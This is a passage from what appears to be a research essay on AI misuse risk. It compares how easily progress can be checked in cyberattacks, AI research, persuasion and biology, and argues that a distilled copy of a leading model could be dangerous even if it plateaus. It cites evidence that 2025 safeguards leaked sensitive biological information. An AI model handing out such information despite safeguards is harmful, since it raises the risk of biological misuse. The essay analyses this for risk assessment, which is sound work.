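| Cyberattacks | Whether an attack works, not stealth or choice of target | Very low | Seconds, after an attempt of minutes to hours | Tens of dollars for a long attempt |
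| AI research | The score on a chosen problem, not whether the problem matters | Low to moderate: lucky runs | Half an hour to weeks | From half an hour on one chip to thousands of GPU-hours |
| Persuasion | Stated opinions, not truth or later behavior | High for one person, low across thousands | Minutes, plus time to recruit people | Small per person, large for a reliable comparison |
| Biology | One measured step, not a whole project | Moderate: single measurements mislead | A day to a month per round | Staff and materials, or an automated laboratory |

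The top and bottom places are fairly secure, but the middle two could change. Persuasion can be checked faster than most AI research, and thousands of people can take part at once. It ranks lower because each person's answer provides so little information. If opinion changes vary from person to person by about 20 points, a developer would need roughly 1,600 people per version to detect a 2-point improvement reliably. In AI research, repeating a half-hour run a few times is often enough. But audience responses are a closer measure of what the developer cares about than a benchmark score is.

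If checkers drive progress, a follower that lost access to stronger models would keep improving fastest at cyberattacks and slowest at biology. Limits on distillation would then slow it most in biology, where it has the fewest other ways to learn.

### A plateau can be dangerous too

This ranking is about which abilities a student can keep improving without its teacher, but a student may be dangerous without that improvement. Suppose causing serious harm takes an ability of 60 on some scale, the leading models are at 80, and a student that only copies them levels off at 70. That student can cause serious harm even though it never overtakes its teacher.

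This argument is strongest in biology. A follower that copies a 2026 model's answers can also copy the corrections to the mistakes that held back Active Site's beginners, without running an experiment. Safeguards did not block all such answers in 2025, since 89.6 percent of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives weak protection. Experts in neighboring fields may be better able than beginners to use a copied model, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

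The main opposing evidence comes from bench trials, in which models that beat most virologists on written tests had at most a modest effect on what beginners could do. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The Active Site result makes a fivefold improvement unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about the models a follower could copy now. A new trial could test the plateau argument directly by giving one group a leading 2026 model, a second group a student model that had only copied it, and a third group the internet alone.
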